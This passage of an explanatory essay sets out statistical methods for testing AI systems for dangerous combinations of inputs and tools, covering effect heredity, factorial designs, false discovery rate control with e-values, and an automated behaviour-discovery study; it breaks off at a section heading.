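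Some evidence suggests that the results of testing small combinations can predict the results for larger ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied changes such as blur, brightness and typing errors to the inputs of five image and language models. With three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 possible tests. They ran the 91 tests with at most two changes and trained a statistical model on the results to predict the 125 tests with all three.

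If the changes acted independently, a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right 50.4% of the time under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). Arif and colleagues instead had the statistical model learn from the pairs how the changes interact. They report an average error of less than 7% over groups of tests, with 60–80% fewer calls to the tested models. The largest error was 10.9 percentage points, for a group that contained only severe triples, none of which had been used in training. They acknowledge that the predictions can fail when three changes interact in a way that does not appear in any pair, and found that adding some triples to the training data helped.

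An error of several percentage points may be acceptable when estimating average accuracy, but it is far too large for finding a combination that causes harm in 1% of runs. Averages can also hide failures that affect many individual requests.

Wan and Wang (2026) measured those hidden failures directly in *M3-Test*. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images and altered the image, the question or both. They used five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, which produced 40 single-change tests and 400 joint tests for every question. Because they ran all of them, they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

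Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The figure for Qwen3-VL was 25.8%. The models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the individual joint tests on those questions, so an average would have made both look almost perfect. Testing only the 25 combinations at maximum strength would still have missed failures, because the models failed another joint test on 14.1% and 11.4% of the questions that passed all 25.

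Random variation does not explain the result. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passed tests failed when repeated. The failures were wrong answers, not dangerous actions, and the four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

The experiment also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

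| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did poorly because Wan and Wang treated four things as separate factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change, and its strength. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown" when slight blur was combined with moderate character errors. An array that covers pairs of factors guarantees a test with both blur and character errors, but not at those particular strengths. Guaranteeing those strengths as well requires covering every combination of the four factors, which takes all 400 joint tests.

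The order learned from other models' failures did better because it started with the combinations that had most often caused failures. It needs no joint results from the new model, but it needs full results from earlier ones, which took about 327,000 to 420,000 model calls to collect in this experiment.

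## The case for assuming that interactions are few and foreshadowed

A covering array reduces the number of tests, but it treats every small combination as equally worth testing. Statisticians who design experiments often assume that most combinations do nothing beyond what their elements do separately, and that the exceptions usually involve elements with effects of their own, called main effects. If that is right, testers can look for main effects first and then test only pairs involving the elements that have them.

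The approach rests on three assumptions. Effect sparsity, a term George Box and Daniel Meyer coined in 1986, means that only a few effects are large enough to matter. Effect hierarchy means that simple effects tend to matter more than complicated ones, so main effects are usually larger than pair interactions. Effect heredity, which Michael Hamada and Jeff Wu described in 1992, means that whether elements interact depends on whether they have main effects. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, named its two versions. Under strong heredity, both elements of a pair must have main effects for the pair to interact, and under weak heredity at least one of them must.

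These assumptions make very small experiments possible. Seven elements have 128 on/off settings, but eight well-chosen runs can estimate all seven main effects. Each estimate also includes three pair interactions that the eight runs can't separate from the main effect, so interpreting it as a main effect relies on hierarchy.

### What the assumptions save

Suppose 6 of the 40 elements have main effects. Under strong heredity, testers consider only the 15 pairs that these six form with each other. Weak heredity adds the 204 pairs that combine one of the six with one of the other 34 elements, for a total of 219. Without either assumption, testers have to consider all 780 pairs.

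The table shows the total number of runs if each pair takes 2,040, the number needed for 80% power in the invented example of reading files and sending data. The last column gives the expected number of false alarms at a threshold of 0.05 if no pair interacts.

| Assumption | Pairs to test | Runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heredity | 15 | 30,600 | 0.75 |
| Weak heredity | 219 | 446,760 | 11 |
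| No heredity | 780 | 1,591,200 | 39 |

In general, if r of n elements have main effects, strong heredity leaves r(r − 1)/2 pairs and weak heredity leaves r(n − (r + 1)/2). The number of pairs under strong heredity does not depend on n, so with 80 elements and still six main effects, it would remain 15. Weak heredity would leave 459 pairs, and assuming no heredity would leave all 3,160.

Finding the main effects takes comparatively few runs. In a balanced factorial experiment, each element is on in half the runs, and equally often whether any other element is on or off, so the same runs can estimate all 40 main effects. But mistakes at this stage carry over to the next. If testers have an 80% chance of detecting each real main effect, and detections are independent, they will find both elements of a pair only 64% of the time. A search that assumes strong heredity would then miss 36% of the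 interacting pairs that satisfy it, while one that assumes weak heredity would miss only 4% of those same pairs.

The saving is also smaller if testers estimate all the effects together from one set of data. Ye and Yang (2018), in *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions*, worked out how quickly the prediction error can shrink in the worst case. Apart from constant factors, the error from estimating interactions is proportional to

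r₂(1 + ln(K/r₂)),

where r₂ is the number of real interactions and K is the number of pairs that heredity allows. With five real interactions, this is 10.5 under strong heredity, 23.9 under weak heredity and 30.2 with no heredity. The corresponding figure for six main effects among 40 elements is 17.4, and the larger of the two figures determines the overall rate. Strong heredity therefore removes 98% of the pairs but reduces the error only from 30.2 to 17.4, because the number of pairs enters through a logarithm. In some other cases, Ye and Yang found, it does not improve the rate at all.

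### Why statisticians accept them

*A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) quotes the statistician David Cox, who thought that large main effects were more likely to lead to appreciable interactions, and that such interactions might matter more in practice. If so, testers with a limited number of runs will have more power to find interactions if they concentrate them on elements with large main effects.

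Heredity also reduces the number of elements to measure. Fifteen interactions could involve 30 different elements, whereas five main effects and the ten interactions among them involve only five. Bien and colleagues call this practical sparsity. When they predicted the origin of olive oils from fatty acids, models with five coefficients used an average of four acids with strong heredity and six without it.

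Another argument is that an interaction without main effects depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary for most measurements. Suppose a chemical yield depends on temperature in Celsius multiplied by pressure, with no main effect of either. Converting the temperature to Fahrenheit moves the zero and adds a main effect of pressure to the formula. Peter McCullagh and John Nelder concluded that there was usually no reason to leave the main effects out of a model that contained their interaction.

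That is good advice for fitting a model, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. A statistician who includes two main effects alongside their interaction can still discover that the main effects are zero, but a tester who skips a pair because neither element shows a main effect will never see any interaction between them.

### How methods use heredity

The simplest way to use these assumptions is to test in stages. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes how Collins and colleagues choose the components of a medical treatment. They tentatively keep each component whose main effect is in the desired direction and drop the others, then examine the interactions. A dropped component can return if it works well enough in combination with another. Under the strict heredity principle, researchers consider an interaction only if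 all its components have large main effects, but Collins and colleagues require this of only one component.

Group screening saves more runs by switching several elements on together. If ten elements produce no change as a group, testers can drop all ten after one comparison. This works well when few elements have an effect, but opposite effects in the same group can cancel out. Group screening can also reveal a pair that is dangerous only in combination, provided both elements are in the same group.

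Chipman expressed heredity as four probabilities that a tester assigns to each pair before seeing the data. They are the probabilities of an interaction if neither element has a main effect (p₀₀), if only the second does (p₀₁), if only the first does (p₁₀), and if both do (p₁₁). Under strong heredity the first three are zero, while under weak heredity only p₀₀ is zero.

No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, so Chipman suggested replacing the zeros with a small number. Overwhelming data could then still show an interaction without main effects. He gave an example from atmospheric science in which the logarithm of an outcome depends on the product of two quantities but on neither separately. Griffin and Brown (2014), in *Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models*, also say that strict heredity is open to criticism. In their model, small main effects make a large interaction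 less likely without ruling it out.

An ordinary lasso is a regression that penalizes the total size of its coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The hierarchical lasso of Bien and colleagues also requires the sizes of an element's interactions to add up to no more than the size of its main effect. For an element with a main effect of 10, the sizes of its 39 possible interactions could total at most 10, and an element with no main effect could have no interactions. Bien and colleagues loosened the constraint to make the calculation practical, but the fitted model still contains no interaction without main effects.

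Several current methods use the same ideas:

- Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, train a neural network to choose each experiment from the results so far. They assume strong heredity, which for 15 elements reduces the possible patterns of active effects from 2¹²⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁵. The method helped most when the budget was small relative to the number of elements.
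- *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) describes simulated searches for five active elements among 40 to 200 candidates. All the simulated interactions were between elements with main effects, so the results don't show how well the method works when heredity fails.
- Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, scan every pair and let the user choose strong, weak or no heredity in one version of their method. They recommend another version, which never requires heredity, when interactions may occur without main effects.

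### Evidence from engineering experiments

These assumptions began as rules of thumb. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) tested them in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, using 113 data sets from 46 published engineering experiments. They called an effect active if it stood out from the noise. *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, a later study by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, reports the 2006 paper's main results. About 41% of main effects were active, compared with 11% of pair interactions, and the median main effect was about four times as large as the median pair interaction. Three-way interactions were rarer still, though more common than the literature on experimental design had assumed.

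Interactions tended to follow heredity. A pair of elements interacted 33% of the time if both had active main effects, 4.5% if only one did, and 0.48% if neither did. The table applies these rates to the example of 40 elements, six of which have main effects.

| Elements with main effects | Number of pairs | Chance of interaction | Expected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 33% | 5.0 |
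| One | 204 | 4.5% | 9.2 |
| Neither | 561 | 0.48% | 2.7 |

Testers who assumed strong heredity would test only the most promising pairs, and one test in three would involve a real interaction. But they would miss about 12 of the 17 interactions, because far more pairs have one main effect or none. If they assumed weak heredity, they would miss about three. This is only an illustration, since 41% of the elements in the engineering data had active main effects, compared with 15% in this example.

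The same rates could serve as Chipman's probabilities. For a pair with two main effects, the odds of an interaction start at about 1 to 2, so evidence that favours an interaction by a factor of 2 makes it as likely as not. The required factor rises to about 21 for a pair with one main effect and about 207 for a pair with none, but testers can still gather evidence that strong.

Weese and colleagues found a similar pattern in 263 sets of results from 134 papers. They counted 58% of main effects and 21% of pair interactions as active at a threshold of 0.05, or 52% and 16% after adjusting for false discoveries. Both elements had active main effects in 65% of the active interactions, only one did in 30%, and neither did in 5%. But the 65% overstates the strength of heredity, because about 34% of pairs would have two active elements by chance when 58% of all elements are active.

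Both studies have limits that matter for AI testing. Li and colleagues identified active effects with a threshold based on the median effect in each experiment. This works when most effects are noise, but it would undercount active effects if most were real. Weese and colleagues could include only published experiments, and 48 of their 134 papers mentioned earlier screening. If that screening removed elements with no main effect, it also removed any interactions that depended on them. Their experiments also had only two to seven elements each. Engineers usually vary quantities such as temperature or pressure, not whether a tool is available.

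### Danger that needs every element

Heredity is least reliable when a harm needs several elements at once. Suppose harm occurs if and only if all k elements of a combination are present. Testers who start with everything off and turn on each element by itself will see no harm. If they then apply strong or weak heredity, they will drop every element and never test the dangerous combination.

A balanced factorial gives a different result. Take one of the k elements. When it is off, there is no harm. When it is on, harm occurs only if the other k − 1 elements are also on, and each of them is on in half the runs. The main effect is therefore

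(1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ − 0 = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

Each of the k elements has a main effect that serves as a warning, but this effect halves with every additional element. The discovery skill that Xie and colleagues studied, a case with two elements, did no harm alone but had a main effect of 16.1 points. The last column below shows how many runs with randomly chosen settings are needed for a 95% chance of at least one harmful run.

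| Elements needed for harm | Effect of one element from a safe baseline | Main effect in a balanced factorial | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50 points | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 points | 23 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.5 points | 47 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.1 points | 191 |

These numbers are small because, when harm has no other cause, a single harmful run reveals the danger. In practice, harm may have other causes. Suppose it occurs in 50% of runs when all k elements are present and in 10% of other runs. Detecting one element's main effect with 80% power then takes about 120 runs for a pair, 390 for a triple, 1,370 for a set of four and 19,000 for a set of six. Once the effect is small compared with the background rate, each additional element roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

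### The same danger under two codings

The contrast also appears in how statisticians write the model. In baseline coding, an absent element is 0 and a present one is 1. If A and B cause harm only together, the harm rate is

AB.

There is an interaction and no main effect, so even weak heredity fails. In centred coding, absent is −1 and present is +1, and the same harm rate becomes

¼ + ¼A + ¼B + ¼AB.

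Both elements now have main effects, so strong heredity holds, although the danger has not changed. Ye and Yang therefore say that heredity conditions are meaningless unless the coding is specified.

The choice of coding also affects sparsity, but in the opposite direction. With baseline coding, a harm that needs six elements has a single effect, the six-way interaction. With centred coding, it has 63 effects, all with the same coefficient: 6 main effects, 15 pair interactions and 42 higher-order interactions. This kind of harm therefore satisfies sparsity only with baseline coding and heredity only with centred coding. It violates hierarchy with both, because the six-way interaction is at least as large as any main effect.

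Baseline coding seems natural for AI tools. *Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments* (2008), a statistical study of gene experiments, recommends it when each factor has a clear null state, and the absence of a tool is such a state. The argument that zero is usually arbitrary is therefore much weaker here. But baseline coding can easily conflict with strong heredity. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), a theoretical paper about language-model agents with many tools, assumes strong heredity even for tools that are useful only together, such as one that retrieves documents and one that analyses them. If zero means that a tool is absent, neither tool has a main effect, so the assumption excludes their interaction.

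Changing the coding can't recover information that the tests never collected. If testers only ever add one element to a safe baseline, they have no runs with two elements present, and they can't calculate what would happen in one. They need a different design, such as one that keeps elements on more often. If each element is on independently in a share q of the runs, the main effect of an element in a dangerous set of k is qᵏ⁻¹. For a set of six, raising q from 50% to 90% increases the main effect from 3 to 59 percentage points.

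At the extreme, testers could start with every element on and remove one at a time. Removing any of the k necessary elements would stop the harm, so each would show the largest possible effect. But as with covering arrays, a safeguard in the full set can mask the danger, and a second combination that causes the same harm can hide the effect of removing an element.

### When averages cancel

A balanced factorial can miss a danger that one-at-a-time testing would find. Suppose an agent that makes payments can be given an accounting tool that records amounts in cents instead of dollars, and a converter that divides amounts by 100. With neither tool or with both, the agent pays the right amount. With the accounting tool alone it pays 100 times too much, and with the converter alone it pays a hundredth of what it owes. Harm occurs when exactly one tool is present, a pattern called exclusive-or.

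In a balanced factorial, the accounting tool has no average effect on harm. It causes harm when the converter is absent and prevents it when the converter is present, so the harm rate is 50% with or without it. The same is true of the converter. Yet the additive interaction is 0 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −200 points, the most extreme value possible. Adding either tool alone to an agent that can already make payments would reveal the danger immediately.

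If the ability to make payments is a third element and all three start switched off, testing one element at a time finds no effect. The accounting tool and the converter are each harmless alone because the agent can't pay anyone, and payments go through correctly without either tool. In a balanced factorial, the ability to pay has a main effect of 50 points, but the two tools still have none. Neither design gives any sign that the tools matter, and even weak heredity excludes the pair.

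Testers could still find the problem by following up the one main effect that appears, which is that of payments. If they keep payments on and add the other elements one at a time, the first of the two tools they add will cause harm. But heredity would not have led them to this test. It allows only pairs that include payments, and neither tool interacts with payments when the other tool is on in half the runs.

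The cancellation is exact only when each tool is on in half the runs. If the converter were on in 60%, the accounting tool would have a main effect of −10 points, averaged over runs with and without payments. A tester who relied on that average might conclude that the tool made the agent slightly safer. Finding the interaction reliably requires testing the pair itself, even when neither tool shows a main effect.

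## The case for searching widely and controlling false discoveries

Heredity saves runs by excluding pairs before anyone tests them, so it can exclude a dangerous one. Testers could instead try any combination, for any reason, and control the errors when they decide what to report. But when about 8 of 780 pairs were dangerous, a threshold of 0.05 gave about 6 real findings and 39 false ones. Supporters of wide search attribute the false findings to the threshold rather than the breadth of the search. If testers can hold the false share of their findings to 5% or 10%, people can rely on most of the findings, however many combinations the testers tried.

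### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, a p-value has to be at or below 0.005 to count as significant. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

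Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a procedure that controls the false discovery rate instead. For a target of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of i × 0.05/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

The table applies both methods to ten invented p-values.

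| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | At or below the second limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.030 | yes |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.040 | no |
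| 9 | 0.480 | 0.005 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.005 | 0.050 | no |

The testers would report seven results without any correction, two with Bonferroni, and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fifth result, even though it misses its own limit, because the sixth meets its limit.

This makes sense if we read the procedure as a search for the cutoff that yields the most findings while keeping the estimated share of false ones at or below 5%. With a cutoff of 0.028, ten tests produce at most 0.28 false alarms on average. Six results pass, so the estimated share is 0.28/6, or 4.7%. A cutoff of 0.026 lets only five results pass, which raises the estimate to 5.2%, and a cutoff of 0.041 raises it to 5.9%.

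Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to 15 outcomes in a trial of a treatment for heart attacks. Four results were significant under their procedure, compared with three under the Bonferroni correction. The fourth was a fall in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095.

Both methods reduce power. Suppose every dangerous pair has the 10-point interaction from the invented table. With 2,040 runs per pair, the power to detect it is 80% at a threshold of 0.05. Bonferroni lowers the threshold for 780 pairs to 0.000064, and the power drops to about 12%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 6,100 runs per pair. With that many runs, Benjamini-Hochberg would find about 91% of the dangerous pairs, with an average of 0.4 false alarms. With only 2,040 runs, it would do little better than Bonferroni, because its thresholds loosen only when several results have small p-values.

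### When combinations overlap

The original proof assumes independent tests, but tests of overlapping combinations often share runs. In the design that reused runs to cut the total to 419,000, the tests of every pair that includes file access use the same runs with file access alone. If those runs happen to show unusually few problems, all 39 interactions with file access look too large.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) reviews what is known about such cases. The guarantee holds under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value for one harmless pair makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests of the overlapping interactions fit this description, because chance results in the shared runs push all their estimates in the same direction. Adding tests of single elements can violate this condition, because a harmful run with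 file access alone raises the estimated effect of file access and lowers its estimated interactions.

For arbitrary dependence, the bound on the FDR grows by a factor of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K,

where K is the number of tests. This is about 7.2 for 780 pairs, so a 5% target guarantees only 36%. For 9,880 triples the guarantee weakens to 49%. These are worst cases, and ordinary overlap may do much less damage, but testers can rarely prove that theirs is ordinary.

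Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing the target by the same factor restores the guarantee, but this makes the procedure much stricter. With the ten p-values in the table, the factor is 2.9 and only the first result remains significant, one fewer than with Bonferroni.

### E-values

Wang and Ramdas avoid the problem by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. It is like the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large sum is evidence against it.

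Suppose the null hypothesis is that a pair causes harm in at most 10% of runs, and testers are worried about a rate of 40%. They start with an e-value of 1, then multiply it by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after each harmful run and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 after each clean one. At a true rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the e-value does not grow on average. If 8 of 20 runs are harmful, the e-value is 4⁸ × (2/3)¹², or about 505, compared with about 0.01 if only 2 are harmful.

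The testers can stop whenever they like or carry the result into another experiment. Wang and Ramdas give the example of an e-value of 3, which is weak evidence, but which testers can multiply by the e-value from a later study. A p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse this way, especially if someone ran the second study because of the first.

The e-BH procedure sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank number k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), where α is the target FDR. It then reports the top k. With ten hypotheses and a 5% target, the e-value must be at least 200 at rank 1, 100 at rank 2, 66.7 at rank 3 and so on down to 20 at rank 10. If the three largest e-values are 150, 110 and 70 and the rest are below 10, the testers report three findings.

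The proof is short. Let R be the number of findings. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false. It also has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. The false share is therefore at most the sum of αE/K over all the true null hypotheses. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected sum is at most α. Expected values add in the same way whether or not the e-values are dependent, so the bound holds in both cases.

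The argument also allows testers to look at the e-values and discard some hypotheses before deciding what to report, but the guarantee fails unless they keep K at the number originally tested. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH.

The weakness of e-BH is its low power. One way to convert a p-value into an e-value is to calculate 0.5/√p, which turns 0.001 into 15.8. That is the largest e-value this conversion gives for the ten p-values in the table, and it is below even the lowest e-BH threshold of 20, so e-BH yields no findings. Wang and Ramdas accept that e-BH will usually find less than Benjamini-Hochberg when the e-values are only converted p-values. They recommend "boosting" the e-values when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known, which often multiplies them by between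 1.3 and 10. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, which means that testers miss real findings because the procedure is stricter than they intended.

Automated searches raise a further problem because they produce hypotheses one at a time and may have to act on each result before the next arrives. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method called LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses up some of it, and each discovery restores some. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%. However, LORD's usual guarantee requires the p-value of each true null hypothesis to be independent of the others.

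### A search run by language models

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied these ideas to searches in which one AI model investigates another. They define behaviour discovery as identifying patterns in a target model's behaviour. A pattern predicts what the model will do with a whole class of inputs, unlike a single embarrassing output. A discovery algorithm receives a target model, a family of hypotheses and a limit on the number of queries, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects. For example, a null hypothesis might be that a model asked to summarize a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

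The first five methods examined rely on a language model's judgement without a statistical test. In the simplest, an agent asks the target model about its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, an "investigator agent" chooses each query based on earlier answers and keeps a research log.

To check the claims, Madras and colleagues tested each reported behaviour again with 100 fresh queries. They couldn't label every claim as true or false with certainty, so they estimated the share of false claims from the new p-values. If a behaviour is not real, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the false claims should land above 0.5. Doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 gives an estimate of the share of false claims. Averaged over all tasks, the five methods' estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95.

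The group then added e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. Each method used half its queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them with new data. The FDR fell to around the target, although it stayed above 20% for some combinations of method and task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The number of true discoveries, those that passed the check with a p-value of 0.05 or less, fell by 36% on average.

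Part of this loss comes from having to fix K in advance. If testers allow for 30 hypotheses but test only 10, every finding needs three times as much evidence as it would with K set to 10. They can't lower K afterwards, because they might stop adding hypotheses once one of them has a lucky run, and the smaller K would then reduce the evidence required just when a false finding looks strong.

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, lets testers use the actual number of hypotheses if they restrict what the search can see. It repeats these steps until the queries run out:

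1. The agent picks an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one.
2. It sends a batch of queries to the target model and calculates a p-value from the answers.
3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies this into the hypothesis's running total.
4. It freezes the hypothesis if the total reaches a preset maximum or the hypothesis has had a preset number of batches.

At the end, e-BH selects which hypotheses to report, with K set to the number tested. In the main version, the part of the system that picks hypotheses to test receives only the broad range each running total falls in, not the target model's answers, so chance details in those answers can't influence how many hypotheses it tries.

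The resulting bound on the FDR is αA + K̄P. Here A is the largest expected total for a null hypothesis that stays below the maximum, P is the probability that a null hypothesis reaches the maximum, and K̄ is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With a target of 5%, the settings shown in the paper give bounds from about 5% to 28%, and testers can lower α to compensate. The experiments used a different bound, which is calculated after each run and holds with about 97% probability.

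The table shows average results at a target of 10%. "Fixed-count e-BH" chooses queries adaptively, as DISCO does, but sets K in advance. The "single-test rule" reports any hypothesis whose running total exceeds 10 and does not guarantee control of the FDR.

| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated FDR, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
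| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Fixed-count e-BH | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Single-test rule | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO more than made up for the loss from e-BH, finding more true behaviours than the investigator agent did without correction. But the single-test rule did about as well, so the experiments don't show that FDR control itself produced the gain. In a separate simulation with known answers, where real effects were scarce, the single-test rule exceeded the target FDR and DISCO did not. On the hardest image task, DISCO made 1.1 true discoveries per run, compared with the investigator agent's 2.3.

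All the tasks were harmless. The agents looked for dishes whose recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English, prompts that produce answers without hedging words, and patterns in the colour of cats, the handedness of people and the symmetry of images. These traits are common enough to show up in small batches. A harm that occurs in 1% of runs could easily be absent from 100 queries, so the same check could reject a real danger. The guarantee also assumes that a model's answers don't depend on earlier queries, which may be false for an agent with memory. And because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, Madras and colleagues could count true discoveries but not misses.

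### The dispute over adjustment

In safety work a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, and the FDR measures only false alarms. In a similar debate among epidemiologists, Rothman (1990) objected in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that any correction that reduces false alarms when there is no effect also increases misses when there is one. He thought scientists should follow leads that may turn out to be wrong if the alternative is to overlook something important.

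He also rejected the reasoning behind routine adjustment. In his view, it depends on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for anything researchers observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls Rothman's objection to adjustment the clearest and notes that he was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

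Andrew Frane replies that Bonferroni's guarantee does not require every null hypothesis to be true. The method also allows a separate conclusion about each hypothesis. This answers the logical objection but not the objection that the correction misses real effects.

The argument about chance is also weaker for AI combinations than for a study of a few suspected causes. In the engineering experiments that Li and colleagues analysed, fewer than 1 in 200 pairs interacted when neither element had a main effect. If pairs of AI tools are similar, chance is the best first explanation for a result picked out of hundreds. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* describes a compromise that some researchers favour. They adjust for multiple comparisons in exploratory work, where chance correlations are common, but not when hypotheses are well targeted and a miss is dangerous, as with a metal detector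 at an airport. A wide search for dangerous combinations fits neither case, because it is exploratory but a miss may be dangerous.

### Estimating everything together

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, doubt that effects are often exactly zero, so they worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting an effect's sign or size badly wrong. They propose estimating all the effects in one model, so that the data on each effect help estimate the others.

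They call this partial pooling. Suppose the true interactions vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and a pair's own data give an estimate y with standard error s. The pooled estimate is

(μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves towards the average. If the average is zero and τ is 2 points, then with 100 runs in each setting, s is about 8 points and an estimated interaction of 20 points shrinks to 1.2. With 1,600 runs in each setting, s is about 2 points and the same estimate shrinks to 10. Bonferroni leaves the estimate at 20 points and widens its margin of error.

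Gelman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a study of exam coaching in eight schools 1,000 times, with small true differences between schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. Pooling doesn't always mean fewer findings, because the model estimates from the data how much the effects vary. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores, which differ a lot between US states, partial pooling supported more confident comparisons than an FDR correction did.

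A multilevel model protects against false findings only in the comparisons that it pools. But some researchers now treat pooling as a complete replacement for multiple-comparison correction. *Generics in science communication* (2026), for example, cites its multilevel model as a reason for making no further correction.

Pooling can also hide the effects that safety testers want to find. Suppose 1% of pairs have a 30-point interaction and the rest have none, so the standard deviation across pairs is about 3 points. If testers model the interactions as normally distributed, an estimate of 30 points based on 100 runs per setting shrinks to less than 4. A better model would allow for a few very large effects among many that are close to zero, but testers would have to expect that pattern to build it in. Gelman and colleagues say that FDR methods may suit genetics, where a few real effects lie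 among a vast number of zeros. A search through pairs of AI tools may be closer to the genetics case than to a study of eight schools.

### What a miss costs

The false non-discovery rate is a counterpart to the FDR that counts misses. It is the expected share of real effects among the results not reported, and it is a poor guide when real effects are rare. In the example with 780 pairs and a threshold of 0.05, testers miss 1.6 dangerous pairs among the 735 they don't report, a rate of 0.2%. With a threshold of 0.001 and the same runs, they miss about 5.4 of the 7.8 dangerous pairs, but the rate is still only 0.7%. If they reported nothing, it would be 1%. The share of dangerous pairs missed describes the problem much better, since it rises from 20% to 69% to 100% in these three cases.

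Whether a weak signal deserves another test depends on costs as well as error rates. If q is the chance that a pair is dangerous, a retest is worthwhile when

q × power of the retest × cost of a miss > cost of the retest.

A retest with 90% power at a threshold of 0.001 takes about 5,400 runs, which cost $540 at 10 cents each. Suppose again that 1% of pairs are dangerous and that the first test had 80% power at 0.05. A p-value of 0.07 in the harmful direction is about three times as likely for a dangerous pair as for a harmless one, so it raises the chance that the pair is dangerous from 1% to 2.9%. A p-value of 0.31 is about a third as likely for a dangerous pair as for a harmless one, so it lowers the chance to 0.3%.

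| Result of the first test | Chance that the pair is dangerous | Retest if a miss would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| P-value of 0.07 | 2.9% | $20,400 |
| Not yet tested | 1.0% | $60,000 |
| P-value of 0.31 | 0.3% | $179,000 |

Neither p-value meets the 0.05 threshold, even before correction. But if a leak of private files would cost $100,000, the first pair is worth retesting and the last is not. If it would cost $1 million, even the pair with the reassuring result is worth retesting. The calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking a useful pair, which is small here because only 1 in 1,000 harmless pairs would fail the retest.

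### A lenient screen and a strict confirmation

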